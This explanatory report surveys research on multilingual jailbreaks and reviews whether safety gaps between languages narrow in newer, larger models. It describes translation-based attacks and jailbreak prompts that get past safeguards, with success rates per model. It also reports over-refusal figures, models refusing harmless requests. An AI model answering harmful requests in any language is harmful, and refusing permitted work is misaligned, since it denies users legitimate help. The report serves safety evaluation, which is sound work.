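# Do larger and newer AI models become safer evenly across languages?

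## What does it mean for safety to improve evenly across languages?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train them to refuse requests that could lead to harm, such as requests for help with fraud or writing malware, but this training works better in some languages than in others. A model may refuse a request in English but answer the same request in Bengali. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* that two leading models of the time gave harmful answers about three times as often in languages with little text online as in languages with plenty of it.

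Developers have since released many larger and newer models. A Bengali speaker might want to know whether those models became safer in Bengali and whether their safety in Bengali caught up with their safety in English. A model can become much safer in Bengali without narrowing the gap with English.

### How a model learns to refuse

Training has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, a developer runs a vast amount of text, much of it from the web, through the model and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts that text well. Deng and colleagues point out that a model's ability to handle many languages comes from this stage. Much of its ability to produce harmful content does too, because the web contains plenty of such content.

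Safety training comes afterwards. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) defines its goal as a model that avoids harmful, illegal or biased output and is still useful. One common method is fine-tuning, where the developer continues training the model on a smaller set of examples, in this case harmful requests paired with refusals. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Developers also use red teams, testers who try to provoke harmful answers so that the next round of training can correct them. All of these methods need examples in a particular language, and people who can write or judge them in that language.

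That language is usually English, which also dominates the pre-training text. Developers rarely publish the exact mix of languages, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it. They had each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt, on the assumption that its output resembles its training text, and ran a language detector over the results. English accounts for 43% of the documents they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but an estimated 92% of the pre-training text of Meta's Llama 3.1, 75% for Google's Gemma 3 and 73% for Alibaba's Qwen 3. Russian is the second most common language in Common Crawl, at nearly 10%, but makes up an estimated 0.5% or so of the pre-training text of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. These figures are rough and come from small models in each family. But for Llama 2, whose mix Meta published, the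 method ranked the languages in much the same order as the real data (a rank correlation of 0.77 for one model size and 0.80 for another, where 1 is a perfect match).

Safety data is also mostly in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets, or 78.5%, contained only English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the imbalance was growing, and that even well-resourced languages other than English got very little attention. This is partly because, as Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) note in *How I Aligned Your Model*, native speakers willing to do such sensitive work are expensive and slow to recruit, and language models often refuse to translate harmful prompts in their place. As a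 result, a model can be fairly fluent in a language even though its training included very few examples of refusal in that language.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

Researchers call a language high-resource if there is a lot of text in it for training models, and low-resource if there is little. They do not agree on the cutoffs. Deng and colleagues classified languages by their share of Common Crawl, counting those above 1% as high-resource, those from 0.1% to 1% as medium-resource, and those below 0.1% as low-resource. In their main test, the high-resource languages were Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and the low-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. English was a separate reference.

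*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a test of models that take both images and text, counts only English and Chinese as high-resource. It puts German, French, Spanish and Japanese in the other group, although each has several times the Common Crawl share that Deng and colleagues required for a high-resource language. The narrow definition makes some sense for Qwen models, because Takase and Honda estimate that English and Chinese together make up about 96% of Qwen 3's pre-training text. It makes less sense for Llama 3.1, whose pre-training text is under 3% Chinese, but the benchmark applies the same definition to every model.

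The meaning of "low-resource" can vary between studies. Deng and colleagues class Swahili as low-resource, but it is the best-resourced of the seven African languages that *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested. A gap between "high-resource" and "low-resource" languages may therefore be a gap between Chinese and Javanese in one study and between English and German in another.

### How researchers test a model

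Later studies mostly follow the pattern set by MultiJail, a test that Deng and colleagues built. Native speakers translated 315 harmful English requests into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample, with a target pass rate above 97%. The researchers gave all 3,150 requests to each model, using settings that keep its answers consistent from run to run. They then machine-translated the answers into English and used GPT-4 as the judge model, an AI model that labels other models' answers as safe or harmful. In a pilot with 30 languages, GPT-4's labels had closely matched those of human raters, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (a measure of agreement that allows for chance, where 1 is perfect).

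Test methods vary between studies. Akinode and colleagues started from machine translations and had two translators per language correct them. *Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes a joint exercise by public bodies, with participants from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. Translators and judge models both make more mistakes in some languages than in others. Some tests also state the harmful request plainly, while others add wording meant to get past a model's safeguards, so a rate from one kind of test is a poor guide to the rate on the other.

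The main result is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers with harmful content. Some papers call it the unsafe rate or the jailbreak success rate. The other answers are either refusals, in which the model explicitly declines to help, or deflections, in which it neither helps nor refuses, usually because it did not understand the request. A deflection may be off topic or incoherent. Akinode and colleagues had their judge, GPT-4.1, sort every answer into one of these three classes, so the three rates add up to 100%.

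How a study counts deflections greatly affects its ASR. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, answers 20 of them harmfully, refuses 50 and deflects 30. If only the harmful answers count as successful attacks, its ASR is 20%. But *Minionese* (2026), another multilingual test, counts every response as a successful attack unless its judge labels it a refusal, which would give the same model an ASR of 50%. A model that understands English well will deflect less in English, so the rule also affects comparisons between languages.

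A model can also get a low ASR by refusing everything, so researchers measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Neuwinger and colleagues found that two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had the same average ASR of 0.4% on translated harmful requests. But Qwen refused 3.5% of harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, while GPT-OSS refused 31.8%. The real over-refusal rates may be somewhat lower, because human raters agreed only 65% of the time that the supposedly harmless requests were harmless. Harmless requests are also useful for testing languages that a model handles poorly, because a refusal in those languages can be a sign that the model did not understand the question, as Akinode and colleagues note.

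### Larger models and newer models

Developers usually release models in families, which share a name and design but differ in size or version. Size is the number of parameters, so an "8B" model has eight billion. Developers can improve a model by making it larger (scaling) or by replacing it with a later release (a version upgrade).

Comparing models of different sizes from the same release isolates the effect of scale fairly well. For example, Neuwinger and colleagues tested the Swiss model family Apertus, which was released in 8B and 70B versions. The two share a generation of data and methods, and the obvious difference between them is size. Models in the same release may still differ in other ways, and outsiders can seldom check because developers disclose so little about their training data.

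Successive releases of a model can differ in many ways besides size. Apertus v1.5 8B has about as many parameters as the earlier 8B model, so size can't explain any change in its ASR, but new pre-training text, new safety training or a change of method could. Takase and Honda estimate that between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, Chinese rose from 16% to 23% of the pre-training text, English fell from 78% to 73%, and all other languages together fell from about 6% to 4%. These are shares, so the amount of text in those other languages could still have grown if the total grew enough. If Qwen 3 protects Chinese speakers better than Finnish speakers, knowing that it is the newer release isn't enough to explain the difference.

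Differences in model size can also confound comparisons between versions. Shi and colleagues compare three generations of Qwen's image-and-text models by averaging over the sizes tested in each: 2B and 7B for the first, 3B and 7B for the second, and 2B, 4B and 8B for the third. The average size is similar across generations, between 4.5 and 5 billion parameters, but the mix of sizes differs. Shi and colleagues also compare sizes within each generation, which is a cleaner test of scaling.

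### Three ways to measure a gap

The language gap is the difference in a model's ASR between two languages or groups of languages. It can be expressed in at least three ways, and it can grow by one measure but not by another.

The simplest comparison is the difference in percentage points, which is one rate minus the other. The ratio is one rate divided by the other. The odds ratio is the odds of a harmful answer in one language divided by the odds in the other. The odds are the share of requests that get a harmful answer divided by the share that do not, so an ASR of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5.

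In a hypothetical model family, the older version has an ASR of 40% in English and 60% in a second language. The newer version has an ASR of 10% in English and 30% in the second language.

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| ASR in English | 40% | 10% |
| ASR in the second language | 60% | 30% |
| Gap in points | 20 | 20 |
| Gap as a ratio | 1.5 | 3 |
| Gap as an odds ratio | 2.25 | about 3.9 |

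The rate of harmful answers fell by 30 percentage points in both languages, so the gap in points did not change. But speakers of the second language used to get harmful answers 1.5 times as often as English speakers, and now they get them three times as often. The odds ratio also rose, from 2.25 for the older version (odds of 1.5 in the second language and 0.67 in English) to about 3.9 for the newer one (odds of about 0.43 and 0.11).

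Public health researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades in studying whether the poor are catching up with the rich. In *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to measuring inequality in maternal and child health, Barros and Victora (2013) explain that when a bad outcome becomes rarer in both groups, the difference between them can shrink while the ratio grows. In their view, the ratio gives an idea of how unfair the inequality is, while the difference gives an idea of how much work is needed to end it. They recommend reporting at least one measure of each kind.

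In the invented example, if English falls from 40% to 10%, the gap in points stays the same if the second language falls to 30%. The odds ratio stays the same if it falls to 20%, and the ratio stays the same if it falls to 15%. The gap narrows on every measure if the second language ends below 15%, and widens on every measure if it ends above 30%. Between those values, two researchers using different measures could report opposite trends from identical data.

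The ratio between two languages can also grow or shrink depending on whether one counts harmful answers or their absence. Count the requests that did not get a harmful answer, and English goes from 60% to 90% while the second language goes from 40% to 70%. English's advantage shrinks from 1.5 times to about 1.3 times, although the ratio of harmful answers has doubled. The odds ratio is the same whichever way one counts, which is a good reason to use it. It is harder to interpret, though, and people tend to read it as a plain ratio, which is roughly right when harmful answers are rare but badly wrong when they are common. *Monitoring trends in socioeconomic health inequalities* (Khang, Yun and Lynch, 2008) gives an invented case in which smoking falls from 75% to 60% in a lower social class and from 60% to 43% in a higher one. The ratio rises from 1.25 to 1.40, while the odds ratio barely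 changes, from 2.00 to 1.99.

All of these measures should be reported with the underlying rates. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, a comparison across countries, found that both the difference and the ratio depend on how common the outcome is overall. If a model answers 90% of harmful requests in English, the rate in another language can be at most 1.11 times as high, and a small gap only means that the model is unsafe in every language. If the English rate is zero, the ratio can't be calculated. Neuwinger and colleagues recorded an ASR of 0% for the open model Olmo-3.1-32B on the original English requests and an average of 13.7% on translated ones, a difference of 13.7 points.

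### Three possible outcomes

If larger or newer models have a lower ASR in every language, the gap between languages can still narrow, persist or widen. If it narrows, the less protected languages are catching up, and more of the same development might eventually close the gap. If it persists, everyone is safer than before, but speakers of some languages remain as far behind as they were. If it widens, most of the gain went to languages that already had the best protection. In the invented family above, the gap persists when measured in points and widens when measured by either ratio.

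The average ASR across many languages cannot show which of these has happened, because it can fall even if one language did not improve. Telling them apart requires the ASR for each language before and after, measured on the same test.

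## Has the language gap found in 2023 closed in newer commercial models?

For plainly worded harmful requests, the language gap has shrunk to almost nothing in several leading commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Some other recent models still have a gap. In a few model families the gap has reversed, and English speakers get harmful answers most often. The early and late studies used different judges and often different requests, so it is harder to say how much of this change reflects better protection for speakers of low-resource languages.

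### The 79% figure

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reported the best-known result from that year. Translating harmful requests into low-resource languages raised the attack success rate (ASR) against GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, from under 1% to 79%. The study used 520 English requests machine-translated into twelve languages, and human raters labelled the answers.

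The 79% ASR counts a request as a success if GPT-4 answered it harmfully in at least one of four languages, so each request had four chances to succeed, while the English original had one. The individual rates were 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani, an average of 35%. If success in each language were independent of success in the others, the combined rate would be about 84%, so the extra attempts are enough to explain the jump from 35% to 79%. The combined rate is relevant to someone deliberately seeking harmful help and willing to try several languages. A Zulu speaker who uses only Zulu faces the 53% rate, which is still more than fifty times the English rate of 0.96%.

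The lower rates in Hmong and Guarani are not a sign of better safety training. GPT-4 refused only 5% of the Hmong requests and 18% of the Guarani ones. About two thirds of its answers in each language were deflections, which often just named the language or translated the request into English.

Attacks succeeded much less often in the other eight languages. Bengali had the highest ASR among them at 13.3%, followed by Thai at 10.4%, while Ukrainian, Chinese, Arabic and Italian were all below 4%. The gap in GPT-4 was therefore very large for a few languages with very little text and modest for most others.

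Deng and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4 on their own test, MultiJail, and got similar rates for most of the languages that the two studies share. The ASR was 0.95% in English (0.96% in the other study), 3.5% in Arabic (3.7%) and 12.7% in Bengali (13.3%). The main difference was in Thai, at 5.1% against 10.4%. Overall, the results are fairly close given that the two teams used different requests, translators and labelling methods. When Deng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of their three low-resource languages, as the other study did with its own, GPT-4's ASR was 22.9%. Most of the remaining gap from the other study's 79% probably comes from the choice of languages, since Bengali, Swahili and Javanese are better resourced than Zulu or Hmong.

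### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

Deng and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, which makes their study an early comparison of two generations on the same test. These are the rates for plain translated requests:

| Language | ASR of GPT-3.5 | ASR of GPT-4 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 0.95% | +0.3 |
| Chinese | 2.22% | 3.49% | +1.3 |
| Italian | 2.86% | 2.54% | −0.3 |
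| Vietnamese | 7.94% | 4.76% | −3.2 |
| *High-resource average* | 4.34% | 3.60% | −0.7 |
| Arabic | 6.03% | 3.49% | −2.5 |
| Korean | 9.84% | 3.81% | −6.0 |
| Thai | 18.10% | 5.08% | −13.0 |
| *Medium-resource average* | 11.32% | 4.13% | −7.2 |
| Bengali | 28.25% | 12.70% | −15.6 |
| Swahili | 7.94% | 6.35% | −1.6 |
| Javanese | 8.57% | 11.43% | +2.9 |
| *Low-resource average* | 14.92% | 10.16% | −4.8 |

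The gap between low-resource and high-resource languages narrowed on every measure. The difference fell from 10.6 to 6.6 points, the ratio from 3.4 to 2.8, and the odds ratio from 3.9 to 3.0. But medium-resource languages gained the most, with their gap to the high-resource group falling from 7.0 points to 0.5.

The improvement in the low-resource group came almost entirely from Bengali, where the number of harmful answers fell from 89 to 40 out of 315. The number fell from 25 to 20 in Swahili and rose from 27 to 36 in Javanese, though the rise in Javanese is small enough to be chance. Deflections in Javanese also rose slightly, from 11.4% to 13.3%, while safe answers fell from 80% to 75%, so there is no sign in these figures that GPT-4 understood Javanese better and therefore answered requests that GPT-3.5 had deflected.

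English had almost no room to improve, since GPT-3.5 gave two harmful answers in English and GPT-4 gave three. Ratios to the English rate are therefore unreliable. The low-resource ASR was 24 times the English rate for GPT-3.5 and 11 times for GPT-4, but one fewer harmful English answer from GPT-4 would have raised the second ratio to 16.

But the upgrade widened the gap with English when the requests came with a jailbreak prompt, extra text meant to defeat the model's safeguards. The English ASR fell from 72.1% to 28.3%, while the low-resource ASR fell from 79.4% to 44.8%. The gap therefore grew from 7.3 to 16.5 percentage points, and the ratio of the low-resource ASR to the English ASR rose from 1.1 to 1.6. The high-resource languages other than English ended up at 40.2%, close to the low-resource group. Chinese (41.9%) and Italian (44.4%) both ended up above Bengali (38.4%), even though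 they have more text available.

### The same test on models from 2025 and 2026

The most direct follow-up is in an appendix to *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test of English and Korean requests related to national security, built jointly by Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute. For the appendix, the researchers reran MultiJail on 13 newer models. The average ASR was 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a gap of 2.3 points or a ratio of 1.1. They concluded that the gap "has largely closed for frontier models", meaning the most capable ones. Their high-resource group includes English, which Deng and colleagues had kept separate.

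The average hides a wide spread between models. In this table, a positive number means that the ASR was higher in the low-resource languages:

| Model | Developer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | LG | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | +0.04 |
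| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | −1.5 |

All the frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic have gaps within one point. Lee and colleagues say the same of Google's, but their own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8 points. Three of the 13 models in their study (Llama 3.1, EXAONE 3.5 and Gemma 2) came out in 2024, although they describe all 13 as releases of 2025 and 2026. Without those three, the average gap is about 0.6 points, and most of that comes from Mistral Large 3.

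Mistral Large 3 is the most informative exception because it is recent and has 675 billion parameters, yet its gap is still 8.8 points. The two models with larger gaps are small and old, so either their size or their age could explain the gaps. Being large and new evidently doesn't guarantee even protection across languages. The gap in Meta's models fell within a few releases, from 17.4 points in Llama 3.1 8B to slightly below zero in Llama 4, but Llama 4 is also far larger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of the upgrade.

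### Is the remaining gap just chance?

Lee and colleagues support their conclusion with a statistical test of the 2.3-point difference. The p-value was 0.24, so if there were no real gap, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time.

The p-value of 0.24 does not fit the amount of data. Lee and colleagues report 81,900 answers, of which about 57,000 would be in the low-resource and high-resource languages. If those answers were independent, a 2.3-point difference would have a p-value far below 0.001. About 2,000 answers would give a p-value of roughly 0.24, and MultiJail contains a similar number of requests, 2,205, in those seven languages. The total is also odd, since 13 models answering MultiJail once would produce 40,950 answers, exactly half the reported number. Even with half the data, the difference would still be clearly significant.

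However, the answers are not independent, because they come from only 13 models, and a model that is weak in Bengali will fail on many Bengali requests. A more cautious test, which treats each of the 13 gaps in the table as one observation, gives a p-value of about 0.13. Taken together, these models did give more harmful answers in low-resource languages, but 13 models with such different gaps are too few to establish that newer models in general do. Neither p-value is evidence that the gap is zero. The near-zero gaps for individual models, such as GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models, are better evidence that it has closed in some models.

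GPT-4's ASR in 2023 was 3.6% in high-resource languages and 10.2% in low-resource ones, while the average for the 13 newer models was above 20% in both. This doesn't show that models became less safe, because the 13 include several with weak safeguards, and the two teams may have drawn the line between safe and harmful differently. But we can't assume that the gap closed because models became as safe in low-resource languages as they used to be in English.

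### Korean as a separate check

The main experiments in *ROK-FORTRESS* offer some independent evidence, though for only one language pair. Lee and colleagues reduced their 1,235 requests to plain questions of one or two sentences and measured how often 14 models complied in English and in Korean, a medium-resource language by the MultiJail definition. They compared the two languages on the requests that did not refer to a particular country.

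Five closed models, which developers offer only as a service, complied more often in English than in Korean, by an average of 4.5 points. These were GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five open models, which anyone can download, showed the older pattern and complied more often in Korean, by an average of 6.0 points. They included Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and Llama 4, all of which had been slightly safer in low-resource languages on MultiJail. A model with no gap on one set of requests can therefore have a clear gap on another.

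Closed models may be safer in Korean partly because they are more cautious in Korean generally. In the main test, which used more elaborate prompts, models also refused harmless requests more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often as in English. If so, Korean speakers get some extra protection but a less useful product.

### Single requests in South African languages and Kiswahili

GPT-4 had done worst in languages other than MultiJail's low-resource ones. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu. They machine-translated MultiJail's English requests, kept only the 47 whose translations scored high for quality, and labelled all the models' answers by hand.

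DeepSeek-V3 was the only model with an ASR above 10% in any of the five languages, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. The other models were from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Marx and Dunaiski concluded that translating a harmful request is no longer enough to get past the safeguards of current models.

They contrast this with an ASR of 83.49% for Kiswahili in 2023, but that figure comes from the part of Deng and colleagues' study that added a jailbreak prompt. For plain requests in Kiswahili, GPT-3.5 had an ASR of 7.94%, so a rate below 10% a few years later is not a clear improvement. The isiZulu result is better evidence of progress, because GPT-4 answered 53% of isiZulu requests harmfully in Yong and colleagues' study. The two studies used different requests, but poor translation is unlikely to explain the drop, since Marx and Dunaiski removed the requests that translated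 badly.

Their sample of 47 requests is too small to show that the gap has closed, since one harmful answer moves a rate by about two points. Language had no statistically significant effect on the share of harmful answers (p = 0.089), but English had the lowest attack success rate in all seven models, as one would expect if a small gap remained. Language did affect how often models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were also older than those in the MultiJail rerun.

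### When English is the least safe language

The largest study of commercial models found that a substantial minority of them fail most often in English. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran MultiJail on 16 models from five families. They tested most models at four settings of the parameters that control how varied the output is, for a total of 61 configurations, and sent each request to each one ten times. GPT-5.2 judged the 1.9 million answers. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to try to separate the causes of failure, but the raw failure rates are enough to compare the families.

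| Family | ASR across all ten languages | Safest model | Least safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | DeepSeek Chat | DeepSeek Chat |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash (preview) |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning |

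In both the Claude and Gemini families, the least safe configuration used a newer model than the safest configuration did. The output settings can't account for much of this, because they changed the ASR of the two Gemini models in the table by at most about one point, while the models differed by 8.3 points. In the GPT family, however, the newer GPT-4.1 mini was safer than GPT-4o mini. In the Grok family, the main difference was whether the model wrote out intermediate reasoning steps before answering.

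These figures are averages over ten languages, so they measure each model's overall safety and not its language gap. They still don't fit the expectation that each release will be safer than the last. One possible explanation is that newer models refuse less readily in general, including when a request is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues found that 45 of MultiJail's 315 requests looked benign or mostly harmless, and a very cautious model can score well by refusing those too.

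The language with the highest ASR differed between model families. For GPT models it was often Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the 2023 studies. But in 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest ASR of all ten languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Counting only one configuration per model gave a similar proportion, 6 of 16, so the result isn't due to some models being counted more than once.

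Grok had by far the largest reversal. Across its 16 configurations, the ASR was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. In the eight non-reasoning configurations, it was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The gap was smaller in the reasoning configurations, at 10.0% in English and 6.8% in Bengali.

The gap reversed in Grok because the model protects English speakers badly, not because it protects Bengali speakers better than GPT-4 did. Grok's ASR in Bengali is about the same as the 12.7% that Deng and colleagues measured for GPT-4 in 2023, when people saw such a rate as a serious failure. In English, Grok's ASR is 22.0%, while GPT-4's was under 1%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but that is unlikely to explain a 21-point difference in English. When Zhang and colleagues had two other models judge a sample of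 Grok's answers, the ASR moved by less than four points.

DeepSeek's results are more encouraging. English was its least safe language, but its overall ASR was about 3%, so no language can have been very far from the average. The same reversal of the language gap can therefore occur in a model that is fairly safe in every language or in one that is unsafe in most of them.

### Does the reversal come from misunderstanding?

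A model might appear safer in Javanese because it can't follow the request well enough to give harmful help. Zhang and colleagues tested this for Grok by having a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, look for answers that showed Grok had failed to understand the language. It found such failures in about 4% of the Javanese answers, 2% of the Swahili ones and under 1% of the Bengali ones.

They then removed those answers, along with requests that the service had blocked, and recalculated the rates:

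| Language | Grok's ASR before correction | After correction | Gap with English after correction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.04% | 22.31% | – |
| Javanese | 15.39% | 16.14% | 6.2 |
| Swahili | 14.68% | 14.99% | 7.3 |
| Bengali | 12.33% | 12.51% | 9.8 |

Correcting for incomprehension reduced the gap with English by only about half a point in Javanese, where incomprehension was most common. Failure to understand the language therefore explains very little of Grok's reversal.

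Subtler misunderstanding could still contribute to this pattern. The check counted every refusal of a harmful request as genuine, even if the model recognized an alarming word without understanding the rest. It also covered only Grok, so it can't rule out incomprehension in the DeepSeek and Claude configurations that showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues read 300 pairs of requests and answers from configurations that were least safe in English. They report that the English answers complied in detail, while the answers in low-resource languages were short refusals.

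Faulty translations could also weaken a request in other languages, and the researchers found some in MultiJail. To see whether the reversal was specific to that test, they ran 53 of the configurations on XSafety, an older set of requests in ten languages, six of which are not in MultiJail. English was again the least safe language in 22 configurations, but eight GPT configurations had joined the group and eight Grok ones had dropped out. The reversal is therefore not unique to MultiJail, but it is not a fixed property of particular model families either, because which language is least safe depends partly on the requests.

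Models were also less consistent in some languages than in others, which averages don't show. Zhang and colleagues sent every request ten times, so they could see how often a model refused a request once and answered it harmfully another time. This was most common in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili and least common in English. A person who repeats a request in Javanese is therefore more likely to get a different result than one who repeats it in English, and a test that sends each request only once would miss this difference.

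Nearly all of the 16 models were small or fast versions, with names such as "mini", "nano", "Flash" and "Haiku", which developers sell as cheaper alternatives to their flagship models. The MultiJail rerun by Lee and colleagues included flagships such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but no Grok model. Because the two studies tested different products, the small gaps in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 may not hold for the cheaper models that many applications use.

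### What an overall safety figure leaves open

Independent tests also lag behind product releases. None of the tests above included Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Mythos 5.1, whose *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's account of the models and their safety tests, dates from September 2026. The card describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards, so a refusal rate measured on one may not apply to the other.

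Developers' summaries of their own tests can fill only part of this gap in the evidence. For Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. These results are useful for judging the model as a whole, but the same overall rate can occur with very different gaps between languages. A model with an average ASR of 2% across ten languages might have a rate of 2% in each, or 1% in nine and 11% in the tenth.

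## What happened to the gap across three generations of Qwen models?

Alibaba's Qwen models became much safer over three generations, but they improved most in English and Chinese. When the harm was in the text of a request, the gap between those two languages and eight others grew from 2.5 to 11.9 points, and it also grew as a ratio and as an odds ratio. Shi and colleagues found this with Lingua-SafetyBench, their test of models that take an image and text together. The Qwen models they tested are open, so they could run seven of them on the same requests with the same settings and compare both generations and sizes.

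### What the benchmark contains

Lingua-SafetyBench has 100,440 pairs of an image and a question about it, with 10,044 pairs in each of ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Japanese, Norwegian, Russian and Spanish. The requests cover eight kinds of harm, including fraud, malware, hate speech and physical harm. They resemble what an ordinary user might ask, without extra wording meant to defeat a model's safeguards.

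In 51,000 of the pairs, the text is harmful and the image is harmless background, such as an ordinary office next to a question about fraud. In the other 49,440, most of the harm is in the image, and the question sounds innocent by itself. A third of those images contain no words, a third show only words, and a third combine pictures and words.

To give a harmful answer to a harmful text question, a model only has to understand the language. When the harm is in an image, the model also has to work out what the image shows and connect that to the question. If it fails, its answer may be harmless only because it is irrelevant.

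The researchers first wrote or collected the requests in English. GPT-5 produced many of them, and people checked the results. The researchers then translated the requests and any words in the harmful images. To catch errors, they translated each item back into English and had at least two native or proficient speakers of the language review it. They threw out about 45,000 candidates for reasons such as a change in meaning or harm that was too weak. Most multilingual tests get less checking than this.

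Shi and colleagues tested eleven open models that people can run on their own hardware. Seven were Qwen models, and the others were Google's Gemma-3-12B, Meta's Llama-3.2-V-11B, InternVL3.5-8B and MiniCPM-V-4.5. They turned off random variation in the output and cut each answer off at 256 tokens (word fragments). They also tested some models with protective prompts, but the comparison of Qwen generations uses only results without those prompts.

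GPT-5 was the main judge model. It received the question in English and the answer in its original language, and labelled the answer safe or unsafe. An answer was unsafe if it engaged substantively with the harmful content. Because there were only two labels, deflections and refusals both counted as safe.

To check the judge, GPT-5, human experts labelled 1,280 answers from MiniCPM, spread evenly over the ten languages. GPT-5 agreed with them on about 93%, from 90.6% in Norwegian to 96.1% in French. Agreement in English and Chinese was 91.4%, slightly lower than the average for the other eight languages.

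### Harm in the text

The average attack success rate (ASR) fell with each generation, and Shi and colleagues report that it fell in all ten languages. These are the averages over the sizes tested in each generation:

| | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes tested | 2B, 7B | 3B, 7B | 2B, 4B, 8B |
| Average ASR, text and image harm together | 53.84% | 46.50% | 31.27% |
| *Harm in the text:* | | | |
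| ASR in English and Chinese | 67.77% | 49.65% | 23.79% |
| ASR in the other eight languages | 70.27% | 56.64% | 35.70% |
| Gap in points | 2.5 | 7.0 | 11.9 |
| Gap as a ratio | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.50 |
| Gap as an odds ratio | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.78 |

The gap widened on all three measures at both upgrades, so the trend here does not depend on the choice of measure. Between the first generation and the third, the ASR fell by 65% in English and Chinese and by 49% in the other eight languages. If it had fallen by 65% everywhere, those eight languages would have ended up at about 25% instead of 35.7%, which is about 11 fewer harmful answers per hundred requests.

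Chance can't explain the pattern. Each language has 5,100 requests of this type, so the margin of error on the gap in points is about one point for each generation.

The gap was small in Qwen2-VL because the model was unsafe even in English and Chinese, where it answered more than two thirds of these requests harmfully. The gap grew as Alibaba made the models safer. Shi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which usually includes far more examples in English and Chinese than in other languages. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the results without access to Alibaba's training data. Takase and Honda estimate that the pre-training data for Qwen's text models is also heavily weighted towards English and Chinese, and this experiment can't separate the effects of pre-training from those of safety training.

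Speakers of the other eight languages still gained a lot. Qwen3-VL had a lower ASR in those languages (35.7%) than Qwen2.5-VL had in English and Chinese (49.7%). By this measure, the other languages were about half a generation behind. The lag was smaller in Qwen2-VL, though, and it would disappear only if a later upgrade helped the other languages more than it helped English and Chinese.

### Harm in the image

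When the harm was in the image, the gap changed sign. Qwen2-VL was less safe in English and Chinese than in the other languages, while Qwen3-VL was safer in them. In this table, a negative number means that the ASR was lower in the other eight languages:

| Harm in the image | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR in English and Chinese | 43.58% | 37.78% | 26.37% |
| ASR in the other eight languages | 35.85% | 37.40% | 29.84% |
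| Gap in points | −7.7 | −0.4 | +3.5 |
| Gap as a ratio | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
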